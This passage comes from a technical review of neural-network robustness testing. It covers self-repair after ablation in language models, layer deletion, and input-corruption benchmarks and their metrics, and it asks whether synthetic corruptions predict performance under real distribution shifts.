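Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, although Rushing and Nanda doubted that it would. Ahmad and colleagues propose that some later units always oppose an earlier unit in proportion to its signal, and that removing the earlier unit merely ends that opposition.

They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on true and false statements, paired so that only one detail differed. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons by a "dose" λ. At λ = 1, a core neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has its value on the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit supported the right verdict, and fitted

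E(λ) = own + γλ

If a later unit contributes 0.3 on its own and has a slope γ of −1, it lowers the score for the right verdict by 0.7 in the intact model and raises it by 0.3 when the core signal is gone. An experimenter who compared only these two measurements would think the damage had reversed the unit's effect.

Of 81 later units and combinations of units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Those doses lie between the fitted ones, so this supports a smooth response but does not rule out a gentle curve. The study covers a single task and only units preselected for an evident connection with words for truth or falsity.

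Suppose a core neuron is at 6 on a true statement and at 4 on its false partner. Setting it to 5 removes the difference between them. An ordinary removal sets it to 0, which is a dose of −5, five times as far from the midpoint as the false statement's value. Later units then receive a strong signal for "false", which is a case of spoofing.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the estimate of 30%, because setting a neuron to the value it takes on another statement may not shrink the running sum the way removing a head does.

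Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found similar opposition between whole layers in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When they scaled the earlier layer's output up or down, the opposition changed roughly in proportion. When they removed that output, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing one. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) attributes part of this cancellation to feed-forward blocks that damp every direction in the running sum, not just the previous layer's contribution.

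The pattern was absent from GPT-2, where Rushing and Nanda did find self-repair, so opposition between neighbouring layers cannot be the whole explanation.

### Finding the backups

The freezing test shows that some compensation in GPT-2 small is active. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Three attention heads contribute much of the correct name's lead over the other, and earlier researchers had identified eight backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues also froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups' output had partly compensated for the removal. This drop was smaller than the 1.11 rise that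 freezing cancelled, so other components had probably made up part of that loss.

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit in the intact network. For example, the toy unit B has zero activation while A is active, so removing B alone has no effect. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each candidate with the main heads present and again without them, and ranks candidates by how much the effect increases.

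This ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, and normalisation did not explain the result. On other tasks, the ranking agreed with the freezing test in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12, so the method is much less reliable on tasks whose heads nobody has mapped.

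These backups are compatible with the counterweight account because they were already contributing in the intact model, and their contribution grew step by step as the researchers removed more of the main heads. Ahmad and colleagues also tested this task and found negative slopes for all seven heads that followed their equation.

### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Each layer in a transformer adds its output to a running sum, so when a layer is deleted, the sum passes to the next layer unchanged. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models typically kept 72–95% of their original predictions, but damage to the first layer was catastrophic. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

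Lad and colleagues suggest that such models resemble an ensemble of many shallow networks, so no single path is essential. Image classifiers fit this idea. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites evidence that residual networks, which also have paths around each layer, tolerated deleted layers even when no layers were randomly removed during training, whereas convolutional networks without such paths did not. An ensemble can lose a member without any other member changing its output, so tolerating a deleted layer is not in itself evidence of self-repair.

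The effect of deleting one layer does not reliably predict the effect of deleting several. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) found that deleting any one of 21 of the 31 layers in LLaMA-2-7B raised perplexity by less than 0.5. But deleting four layers from a Mistral model gave perplexities from 8.7 to 134.7 across three random selections of layers.

Removing several parts together can also do less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. *Accordion* (2026) studied a model that runs some of its layers twice, and removed the second pass from three layers at a time. When the three layers were adjacent, joint removal did 15–33% of the summed separate damage, compared with 96–103% when they were spaced apart. The second passes of adjacent layers may depend on one another, so that removing one already makes the others less useful, but the experiment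 does not identify the mechanism.

Swapping two layers tests whether their order matters, not whether the model needs them, because both still run. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared swapping two layers with copying one over the other as ways to choose which layers to delete. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the layers chosen by swapping did several times less damage than deleting those chosen by copying, but in Llama-3.1-8B the two methods worked equally well.

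How well a network compensates also depends on the task. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) switched off attention in the first third of Falcon-H1's layers. The model's score for choosing plausible continuations fell from 0.512 to 0.442, while its score on school mathematics fell from 0.400 to 0.040.

### Robustness or measurement error

Whether compensation counts as robustness depends on what the experimenter wants to know. It does for an engineer asking whether a network will keep working after a part fails. The total effect is the right measure for this purpose, whether a duplicate, a backup head or the final normalisation preserved the answer. By this measure, GPT-2 small loses about a tenth of its lead in the name-completion task without the three main heads.

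The same number would mislead a researcher who asks what those heads do in the intact model. Compensation is a measurement error for that purpose, and the researcher would get a better answer by measuring direct effects, freezing the backups, or removing the backups together with the heads. But if someone removes units to delete a dangerous ability, compensation is part of the outcome they need to measure, because it may let the ability survive.

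Random removal curves include compensation only to the extent that the masks leave the compensating units in place. As the removal rate rises, the masks remove those units more often.

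## How features are transformed and the damage measured

The other kind of test keeps every unit and alters features instead. A feature may be part of the input, such as a pixel's brightness or a sensor reading, or an activation inside the network.

### Severity and the degradation curve

A transformation T takes an input x and a severity s and returns an altered input, T(x, s). At s = 0 it changes nothing. If f is the network and yᵢ is the correct answer to item i, the accuracy at severity s is

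A(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ [f(T(xᵢ, s)) = yᵢ]

where the square bracket equals 1 if the network's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Plotting A(s) against s gives the degradation curve. Random transformations such as noise need several draws at each severity, like the masks in a removal test.

A degradation curve has no natural end, unlike a removal curve, which ends when all the tested units are gone. The experimenter has to choose the maximum amount of blur, for example, and the area under the curve depends on that choice. Different transformations also have no common unit of severity, so "level 3" blur and "level 3" rotation need not be equally hard.

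The formula uses the original answer yᵢ at every severity, which is valid only if that answer is still correct after the transformation. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a network that outputs "9" has read it correctly, but the formula counts an error. If the altered input could not occur in use, a failure may help to show what the network relies on, but it is weak evidence of how the network will perform.

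### Common transformations

| Transformation | Severity setting | Is the original answer still correct? | Could the result occur in reality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant | Size of the shift | Yes, if only the measurement changed | Yes, from a miscalibrated sensor |
| Rescaling | Multiplying factor | Yes, if only the measurement changed | Yes, from a weak signal or low contrast |
| Noise | Standard deviation | Yes, until it hides the content | Often, as in photographs taken in low light |
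| Blur | Radius | Yes, until the relevant detail is gone | Yes, from poor focus or movement |
| Geometric change | Angle, crop or distortion | Not if the answer depends on position or direction | Usually |
| Shuffling a feature across examples | Share of examples shuffled | Often unclear | Each value could, but the combination may be impossible |
| Losing an input channel | Share of channels or time lost | Yes, but it may be impossible to work out | Yes, from a broken sensor or connection |
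| Noise in activations | Noise relative to each unit's normal variation | Yes, because the input is unchanged | Rarely from any input, but possibly from faulty hardware |
| Interpolating activations | Share taken from another input | Only if both inputs have the same answer | Often not |

For the first two rows, the correct answer depends on the cause of the change. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) added offsets of up to 0.75 standard deviations to sensor readings and, in a separate test, shrank the signal to as little as a quarter of its size. They left the forecasting target unchanged, because a faulty sensor does not affect what happens next in a wind turbine or on a road. A real change can produce the same readings but require a different answer. For example, a weather forecast should probably change if the air is 3 degrees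 warmer, but not if the thermometer reads 3 degrees too high.

Noise needs to be scaled to each feature. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, multiply the noise by the feature's standard deviation and round the result for features that take only whole numbers. They don't alter categories such as gender, because a different category would change the meaning of the record. For small photographs, Lassance and colleagues set the noise level relative to the signal strength and generate 40 noise patterns.

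Geometric changes to an image often affect the correct answer to a question about it. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Mirroring the images left to right lowered accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning, and swapping the colour channels lowered it by 3.2 points. Saxena and colleagues kept the original answer key, so a model could be marked wrong for correctly answering a question about left and right in a mirrored image, or about colour in a colour-swapped one. Some of the measured damage may therefore be due to errors in the key.

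Shuffling applies resampled replacement to inputs. The experimenter replaces one feature's value in each example with the value from another example chosen at random. In a network that estimates rent from floor area and number of rooms, this could produce a flat of 20 square metres with six rooms. That combination is not real, so there is no correct rent to compare with the output. Shuffling is therefore better suited to measuring reliance on a feature than to predicting performance in use, though a small drop in accuracy may mean only that another feature carried the same information. If each example has a probability s of receiving a shuffled value, the expected accuracy is (1 − s)A(0) + sA(1), where A(0) is the accuracy with no values shuffled and A(1) is the expected accuracy with all of them shuffled. Expected accuracy is linear in s, so testing intermediate severities is unnecessary.

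When an input channel is lost, the network still needs a number in its place, as it does for a removed unit. Windmann and colleagues simulated a stuck sensor, which repeats its last valid reading, and a gap in all channels lasting up to half of the input period. For a vision-language model, the missing channel can be the whole image. When Saxena and colleagues tested models without the image, accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Many of the MMMU-Pro questions that these models got right evidently did not require the image.

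### Altering activations inside the network

Noise in a hidden layer takes three steps:

1. Run ordinary inputs through the network and record the standard deviation σᵢ of each unit in the layer.
2. Run a test input up to that layer to obtain the activations hᵢ.
3. Replace each hᵢ with hᵢ + sσᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and run the remaining layers.

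Without the factor σᵢ, the same noise could overwhelm a unit that varies by 0.1 and be negligible for one that varies by 100. Morcos and colleagues scaled the noise this way when they tested networks trained on shuffled labels.

Interpolation mixes the activations from two inputs, x and x′:

h(s) = (1 − s)h(x) + s h(x′)

If the experimenter does this to a whole layer, and later layers receive input only through that layer, the network's output at s = 1 is exactly its output for x′. Scoring this output against the correct answer for x would be a mistake unless x′ has the same correct answer. The "doses" in Ahmad and colleagues' study of self-repair mix values in the same way, but for only one or two neurons.

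The five-unit network that classifies lines shows why mixed activations may not correspond to any input. The left column gives activations of (2, 0, 0, 0, 1) and the right column gives (0, 2, 0, 0, 0). Halfway between them is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.5), so "vertical" wins by 2.5 to 0. No image can produce these activations, because h₁ and h₂ are never both positive. Averaging the two images instead gives four equally grey pixels, for which every activation is zero and the scores tie. Mixing the activations therefore overstates the network's confidence halfway between the two images.

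### A shift that damages only one class

Suppose a classifier answers "positive" whenever a score is above zero. The two classes are equally common, and their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +2 for positive cases and −2 for negative ones. A miscalibrated instrument lowers every score by δ. The accuracy is then Φ(2 − δ) on positive cases and Φ(2 + δ) on negative ones, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

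| Scores lowered by | Accuracy on positives | Accuracy on negatives | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

At a shift of 3, the classifier misses five out of six positive cases, but its overall accuracy is still above chance. The damage is even harder to see when positives are rare. If they make up a tenth of the cases, a shift of 2 lowers overall accuracy only from 97.7% to 95.0%, even though the classifier now misses half of the positives.

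The shift destroys no information. Moving the threshold from 0 to −2 would fully repair a shift of 2, and a measure based only on the order of the scores would show no damage. Adding independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score lowers overall accuracy to 92.1%, almost the same as after a shift of 1, but the noise harms both classes equally and no change of threshold can undo it. Multiplying every score by a positive number does not change accuracy, because no score changes sign, but it would change any probabilities calculated from the scores.

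A degradation curve of overall accuracy cannot show whether accuracy fell because of a calibration problem or because information was lost. Plotting each class separately and checking whether a new threshold restores accuracy would show which is the cause.

### ImageNet-C and corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) standardised such tests for image classifiers. Its dataset, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions at five severities to ImageNet's validation images. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Where possible, they vary between images; for example, each image gets a different fog pattern. Researchers were not supposed to train or tune models on these corruptions, because doing so would exaggerate the models' robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied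 four others for use during development.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet. If E_s,c is the error rate under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE_c = Σₛ E_s,c(model) / Σₛ E_s,c(AlexNet)

The mean corruption error, mCE, averages this over the 15 corruptions. A model can have a low mCE just because it makes few errors on clean images, so they also defined a relative version that counts only the increase in errors:

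Relative CE_c = Σₛ [E_s,c(model) − E_clean(model)] / Σₛ [E_s,c(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)]

ResNet-50, a newer classifier than AlexNet, had a much better mCE (76.7% against AlexNet's 100%) but a slightly worse relative mCE (105.0% against 100%). Suppose, for example, that a corruption raises AlexNet's error from its clean level of 43.5% to an average of 80%, and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to 61%. ResNet-50's corruption error is then 61/80, or 76%, while its relative corruption error, which compares the increases in error, is 37.1/36.5, or 102%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet.

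The relative measure favours models that make more errors on clean images. If a corruption made every image unrecognisable, both networks would be wrong almost every time. AlexNet's error would rise by about 56.5 points and ResNet-50's by 76.1, giving ResNet-50 a relative error of about 135%, even though neither network could have done better. Comparisons between models with similar clean accuracy are safer. DenseNet-121's clean error of 25.6% was slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but its mCE of 73.4% and relative mCE of 92.8% were both lower.

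Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured stability, without using correct answers, by counting how often a classifier's prediction changed between neighbouring frames in sequences where each image differs slightly from the last. When the scale of the image changed gradually, ResNet-18's prediction changed 15.6% of the time.

These formulas are still in use, but the tests have broadened. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes two successors. ImageNet-C̄ uses corruptions that look different from the originals, and ImageNet-3DCC uses 3D geometry to make effects such as fog and poor focus more realistic. Studies from 2026 apply the same approach to vision-language models and to forecasts from sensor data.

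### Stronger corruption is not always harder

Saxena and colleagues tested 42 transformations at three severities and seven that are either on or off, such as mirroring, which gives 133 altered versions of each test. Their main results cover nine open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, on 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro.

The mildest setting of glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered MMBench accuracy by 8.1 points on average. The strongest JPEG compression lowered it by only 0.3 points in the Qwen models and 0.6 in the InternVL models. So the damage to an image's appearance is a poor guide to the damage to a model's answers. Severity could still matter, because the "low" and "high" settings were not on the same scale across transformations.

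A fairer check compares severities of the same transformation. Saxena and colleagues recorded a violation whenever accuracy dropped more at low severity than at medium, or more at medium than at high. The violation rate was 30.2% on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. The rank correlation between severity and damage was 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

Much of the higher rate may be noise. If a transformation had no real effect, its three results would fall in a random order. Only one of the six possible orders rises at both steps, so the violation rate would be 83% if there were no ties. On MMMU-Pro, even the high setting lowered accuracy by no more than 1 point in half of the cases. Saxena and colleagues argue that the violations reflect true model behaviour because they fixed the random seeds, but fixed seeds don't remove the error from using a small sample of questions. With 532 questions,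 if 5% of the answers differ between two severities, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1 point.

The paper also treats ties inconsistently. The main text does not count a tie as a violation, but the caption above the published rates describes counting every case where the drop does not increase, which includes ties. Ties are common when a transformation changes few answers, so the choice could noticeably affect the rates.

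Glass blur is a more convincing case. The average drop on MMBench shrank as severity rose from low to medium to high, from 7.0 points to 5.6 and 4.1 in the Qwen models and from 9.8 to 8.3 and 7.1 in the InternVL models. Glass blur moves neighbouring pixels and smooths the image, and the setting that increased with severity was the amount of smoothing. More smoothing may have partly hidden the displaced pixels, though nobody has tested this explanation.

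Higher severity still did more damage overall. Out of 378 combinations of model and transformation on MMBench, accuracy fell by more than 10 points in 2 at low severity, 9 at medium and 38 at high. The largest drops came from enlarging images sixfold, which lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points. Experimenters should therefore test the full range of severities, because testing only the highest would understate the damage from glass blur and testing only the lowest would miss most of the serious failures.

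### Why a weak model can look stable

A model that performs badly from the start may show only a small drop in performance when its inputs are transformed. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, address this problem in models that predict the movements of road users. They held out unusual scenes from a driving dataset and trained the models on the rest. For one test, they held out the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users and then deleted those road users. Ideally, this should not change a model's predictions. Their other two tests used unaltered scenes.

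The naive model's only input is the car's own past path, with no map or other traffic. In the test with deleted road users, its error at the end of the predicted path was 11.4 metres on familiar scenes and 12.8 on held-out ones, an increase of 12%. Wayformer's error rose from 2.4 to 2.9 metres, or 21%. By percentage increase, the naive model is more robust, although its error grew by more metres and was more than four times Wayformer's.

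Navarro and colleagues therefore give each model two scores. Both start from the ratio

ρ = (error of the reference) / (error of the model)

and combine the ratios for familiar and held-out scenes as √(ρ_seen × ρ_unseen), averaged over five measures of error. For *quality*, the reference is the naive model. For *stability*, it is the same kind of model trained and tested on a random split of the data. Averaging the published scores over the three types of shift gives:

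| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model ranks first for stability but last for quality, so showing both columns keeps readers from mistaking it for a good choice.

The stability score can also mislead, because it can improve even when error on held-out scenes rises. With the safety-critical split, Wayformer's final error was 2.11 metres on familiar scenes and 2.36 on held-out ones, more than 11% higher. With a random split, the errors were 2.31 and 2.33. The stability for this measure is √((2.31/2.11) × (2.33/2.36)), or 1.04, which looks like an improvement. Removing the difficult scenes made the familiar part easier, and that gain outweighed the loss on the held-out part.

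The naive model's first place also depends on one of the three shifts, in which the held-out scenes have unusual road layouts. Its final error there was about 8 metres on both parts of the data, compared with 10.6 on both parts of the random split. Both splits divide the same 45,000 or so scenes, so dividing them differently could not by itself lower the error on both parts. The model probably trained better that time, and Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split. On the other two shifts, its stability was 0.95, below the averages for Wayformer, MTR and SceneTransformer.

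### Comparing relative scores

A robustness ranking can depend on how the experimenter expresses the drop in accuracy. Suppose a test has four options per question, and corruption lowers model A's accuracy from 90% to 80% and model B's from 60% to 54%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under corruption | 80% | 54% | A |
| Drop in points | 10 | 6 | B |
| Drop as a share of clean accuracy | 11.1% | 10.0% | B |
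| Drop as a share of the advantage over guessing | 15.4% | 17.1% | A |
| Error under corruption divided by clean error | 2.00 | 1.15 | B |

*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) measures damage as the drop in accuracy divided by clean accuracy. It tests seven vision-language models on images that have been blurred, rotated, cropped or reduced in contrast. On chemistry questions from ScienceQA, LLaVA-NeXT scored 39.36% with clean images and averaged 39.36% with corrupted ones, a drop of zero. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 87.23% to 84.18%, a relative drop of 3.5%. LLaVA-NeXT's apparent stability could mean that its answers hardly depended on the image, which would be close to a floor effect.

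Rehman and Shafique combine this drop with changes in calibration, in the variety of answers and in the kinds of new errors. Their combined index does rate Qwen as more robust, at 0.073 compared with 0.182, where lower is better. But the index has no meaning when the relative drop is undefined. On a harder chemistry exam, Claude Opus 4.7 got no questions right even with clean images, so calculating its relative drop requires dividing by zero, yet the paper reports an index of 0.298. The published clean accuracies on that exam are all multiples of 1/46, which suggests that it had only 46 questions.

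Saxena and colleagues instead divide the drop by the accuracy a model gains from seeing the image. This accounts for questions that a model can answer from the text alone, but it is unreliable when the gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% on MMMU-Pro with images and 24.4% without, a difference of about 38 questions. Its average relative drop was −6.8%, the best of the nine models, meaning that corruption seemed to improve its accuracy. It ranked sixth by mean corruption error, which reflects how many answers were wrong.

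Windmann and colleagues measure the damage to forecasts by dividing the average squared error under a fault by the squared error on clean data. They calculate this ratio for eight faults, drawing the severity at random from the full range, and report the highest ratio along with the clean error and the error under the worst fault. On data from freeway sensors, a simple rule that repeats the previous 24 hours had a clean error of 1.270, nearly three times the 0.453 of PatchTST, a trained model. The worst fault raised the simple rule's error by only 21%, while PatchTST had the second-highest ratio of all the models tested.

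Reporting all three numbers also helps judge attempts to improve robustness. On the freeway data, training on inputs altered to cause large errors raised the ratio even though the forecasts improved. It reduced the average error under the worst fault, but reduced the clean error proportionally more. RevIN, which normalises each stretch of input by its own mean and spread, also raised the ratio, but it made the forecasts worse when a sensor failed. It lowered the clean error by 0.063 on average and increased the error under the worst fault by 0.071.

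Levene and Harris plot a similar ratio against the strength of the noise and call the result a robustness curve. At each noise level, they divide the 95th-percentile error across random draws by the error without noise. They then fit an S-shaped function, the Gompertz curve, and mark its "knee", where it bends most sharply before its steepest part. The fit was very close for five networks, each trained on a different dataset.

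Their summary index is much less useful than the curves because, to compare shapes, they rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1, which discards how large the error becomes. The network that predicts cancer deaths from the calendar year ranks as the most robust, with an index of 0.99, even though its error doubles at a noise level of only 0.055 standard deviations, a lower level than for any other network. At the knee of its curve, the error is 17.6 times the original. The network for heart disease ranks fourth of the five, with an index of 0.28, but its error never doubles within the tested range. Ranking the networks by the noise level at which their error doubles would put heart disease first and cancer deaths last.

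## Whether robustness in one test predicts robustness in another

An engineer who adds artificial fog to test images usually wants to know how well a network will handle real fog. The test has predictive validity for that purpose if, across many models, its scores predict accuracy in real fog better than accuracy on the original images does. To check this, the engineer has to measure accuracy on separate images taken in real fog, for enough models to estimate a correlation.

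The comparison must include ordinary accuracy because it already predicts a great deal. In the networks that Morcos and colleagues trained, the area under the removal curve closely tracked ordinary test accuracy. If this area had a correlation of 0.9 with ordinary accuracy, and ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy under some shift, the area would have a correlation of about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86 with shifted accuracy even if it added no information beyond ordinary accuracy. Reporting only the 0.86 would make unit removal look like an excellent test of robustness to that shift.

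### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, deal with this problem by subtracting the accuracy that one would expect anyway. They define a model's effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models typically reach at a given standard accuracy. To estimate it, they convert both accuracies to log-odds, log(x/(1 − x)), and fit a straight line through models that had no special robustness training.

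In their example, model A falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and model B from 90% to 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points, while A loses only 5. To calculate ρ, we also need β. If the shift halves the odds of a right answer in ordinary models, a model with 80% accuracy (odds of 4 to 1) should fall to odds of 2 to 1, or 66.7%. A is 8.3 points above that. A model with 90% accuracy (odds of 9 to 1) should fall to odds of 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. B is 5.8 points below that.

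A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. In one of the tests by Taori and colleagues, a classifier scores only if it labels every one of several neighbouring video frames correctly. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test. But ResNet-50 models trained that way were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on it than a standard ResNet-50. The training had reduced their accuracy on ordinary frames so much that even a small further drop left them less accurate than the standard model.

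### From artificial corruptions to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. One condition used ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Among models without special robustness training, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

They then examined whether the remaining models that were unusually robust to artificial changes were also unusually robust on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions, which accounts for only about 6% of the variance, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

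Part of the reason may be statistical. Ordinary accuracy explains most of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, and the most robust of the highly accurate models had an effective robustness of only 1 or 2 percentage points. The dataset has 10,000 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point. Sampling error less plausibly explains why several models with high effective robustness to corruptions had little or none on ImageNetV2.

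Robustness did carry over to some other natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, a model trained on images artificially altered with two methods called DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Accuracy under some single corruptions, such as Gaussian blur and changes in brightness, predicted accuracy on newly collected datasets better than accuracy under others did, but models trained on blurred or brightened images gained no substantial effective robustness on those datasets.

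Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, replied that the choice of corruptions matters. They counted two corruptions as overlapping if training on either one made a network more robust to the other. They used this measure to sort 40 corruptions into six categories, most of them intuitive, such as blurs, colour distortions and spatial changes. They assembled thousands of test sets with different mixtures of categories. For 21 models, they correlated the average loss of accuracy on each artificial set with the loss on five natural ones, including ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R.

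For sets of six corruptions, the average correlation rose from 0.668 when the corruptions came from two categories to 0.716 when they came from all six categories. Sets with three corruptions from every category reached 0.748, while two existing sets, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, each averaged at most 0.702. On ImageNetV2, however, both existing sets had correlations above 0.85, compared with 0.785 for the new sets. Laugros and colleagues could not explain this exception.

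These figures are not comparable with the 0.24 from the earlier study, because they are based on raw drops in accuracy instead of effective robustness. Both drops are measured from the same clean accuracy, which alone can make them correlate. If models' accuracies on clean, corrupted and naturally shifted images varied independently and by the same amount, the two drops would still have a correlation of 0.5. Laugros and colleagues write that they checked that the models had comparable clean accuracy. That is surprising, since the models range from ResNet-18 to a version of ResNeXt-101 that is usually more than 10 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet. The reply makes a good case for varied and balanced corruptions, but it doesn't establish that they predict natural shifts better than ordinary accuracy does.

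The same gap remains in more recent work. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They trained the models on clear images and compared their scores on 15 artificial corruptions with their scores on real images taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

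| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real shifts on average, and even that researchers don't need to photograph real ones. The results for individual conditions are less encouraging. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, and artificial frost predicted it better. This may be because some of the correlations reflect how good the models are in general rather than how well they handle the particular condition. The study correlated raw scores without adjusting for accuracy on clear images, so its results can't rule this out. The standard brightness corruption makes images lighter, so its weak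 correlation with real night conditions is less puzzling.

### From one severity to the next

Predictions can fail even when the type of corruption stays the same. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added noise to handwritten digits in ten equal steps, up to a standard deviation of 0.8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They trained networks on clean digits and the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed to help with shifted data. For each method they picked the three models, out of 20, that did best at the fourth step, and followed them to the next two:

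| Network and training method | Noise of 0.32 | Noise of 0.40 | Noise of 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

Accuracy fell as noise increased, as expected, but the models' ranking also changed, so their ranking at one noise level did not reliably predict their ranking at another. CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup at the first of these noise levels and more than 10 points behind two steps later. The two ResNet-50 methods were nearly tied at first and ended almost 22 points apart, although the last figure for ordinary training is uncertain (±14.6 points).

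The ranking of methods also depended on the network. A method called VREx beat ordinary training by 12 points in the small network at a noise level of 0.32, but was 33 points worse in ResNet-50.

Li and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on different features. Maps of the most important pixels indicated that an ordinarily trained network used small local details, while one trained with CAD used more of the digit's overall shape. Noise destroys local details first, so a network that depends on them can look excellent until the noise is strong enough to erase them.

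Even after large-scale pretraining, a model's robustness at one severity of shift is only weak evidence of its robustness at another. CLIP models, which learn from huge numbers of captioned images, adapted well to new tasks but sometimes lost disproportionately more accuracy than networks trained from scratch under very mild shifts that were rare in CLIP's pretraining data. The glass blur results of Saxena and colleagues from 2026 illustrate that severity is still an unreliable guide in newer models.

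### From lost sensors to noise

*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (Kurosawa, 2026) compared robustness to missing inputs with robustness to noisy ones. The task was to detect events, such as small earthquakes or machine faults, in short recordings from eight sensor channels. The data came from seismometers, a fibre-optic cable in a borehole and industrial machinery.

Kurosawa trained four detectors with sensor dropout, which sets each channel to zero with a probability of 0.2. One of them, CEPHALON, has eight parallel processing blocks and three output blocks so that it can still work if some are removed. The other three were standard designs. The results below are given as AUC, the probability that a detector scores a recording with an event higher than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. All four detectors had an AUC of at least 0.99 on clean data.

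| Detector | Four sensors lost | Seven sensors lost | Noise at −2.5 dB | Noise at −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.939 | 0.899 |
| Convolutional network | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.572 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.532 | 0.502 |
| Small transformer | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.805 | 0.698 |

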